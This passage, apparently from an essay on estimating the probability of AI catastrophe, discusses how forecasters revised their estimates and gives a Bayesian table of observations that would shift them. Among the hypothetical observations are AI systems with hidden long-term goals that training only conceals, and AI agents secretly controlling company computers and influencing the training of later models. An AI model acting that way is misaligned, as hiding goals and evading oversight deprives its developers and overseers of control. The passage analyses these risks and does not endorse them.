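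Most of the rise came from a change of method. The author stopped reducing the estimate on the grounds that past prophecies of doom had failed and that AI developers and officials had seemed calm. The estimate is now a weighted average, with 60 percent of the weight on the superforecasters' figure of 0.88 percent and 40 percent on the author's own figure of 42.2 percent. The superforecasters' figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, so the two are not estimates of the same thing. Even if the author became certain of doom, this formula would give only about 40.5 percent. Evidence about AI could therefore raise the estimate to 50 percent only if the superforecasters also raised their figure or the author gave it less weight.

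Gowers changed his mind about AI risk without giving a probability. He used to worry about climate change instead of AI, and admits that he avoided studying extinction risk partly because he feared it would oblige him to take on moral responsibilities. He began to look into it when the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

These people mostly reconsidered arguments, came to trust different experts, or noticed that a danger had never felt real to them. Such changes can be reasonable, but they did not come from new observations. A reader who has already considered the same points should not change their estimate just because someone else did.

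### What would take an estimate past 50 percent or below 10

Someone at 20 percent needs a Bayes factor of 4 to reach 50 percent, but a factor of only 2.25 in the other direction to fall to 10 percent. The table lists observations that could produce most or all of such a shift within the next few years. The probabilities are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it if doom is coming | Chance if it isn't | New estimate, starting from 20% |
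|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training at several companies repeatedly produces AI with hidden long-term goals, and further training only hides them better | 40% | 8% | 56% |
| AI causes a million deaths, and governments and companies carry on much as before | 15% | 3% | 56% |
| A group of AI agents secretly controls part of a company's computers for months and influences the training of later models | 30% | 10% | 43% |
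| Outside auditors with full access find that several generations of stronger AI behave as predicted, even when the AI cannot tell that it is being tested | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Researchers plant hidden goals in the strongest models, and other researchers find nearly all of them without being told what to look for | 15% | 45% | 8% |

The first observation would move the estimate so much because it is evidence about several steps to catastrophe. If researchers searched thoroughly for AI of this kind and found none, the estimate would fall from 20 to 14 percent under the same probabilities.

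A few more years without a disaster would move an estimate much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers a similar case, sending new weapons to Ukraine. Suppose two theories are equally likely, one that each new weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking a nuclear attack and the other that it has no chance. After three weapons and no attack, the probability of the dangerous theory has fallen only from 50 to 48.5 percent. If each new AI model likewise had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a dangerous world, it would take about 34 harmless releases to halve the odds that we live in one.

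No single observation in the table would bring the skeptical superforecasters close to 50 percent either. A factor of 5 would raise their estimate from 0.38 percent to about 1.9 percent. They would need three or four independent findings of that strength, or a reason to think their starting point was wrong.

A binding treaty that stopped companies from building superintelligence could also bring an estimate below 10 percent, if governments could check that everyone obeyed it. Someone who puts P(doom|AGI) at 60 percent and expects such a treaty to leave a 10 percent chance of AGI would have an unconditional estimate of about 6 percent. Their P(doom|AGI) might not change, because the treaty would make AGI less likely without making it safer.
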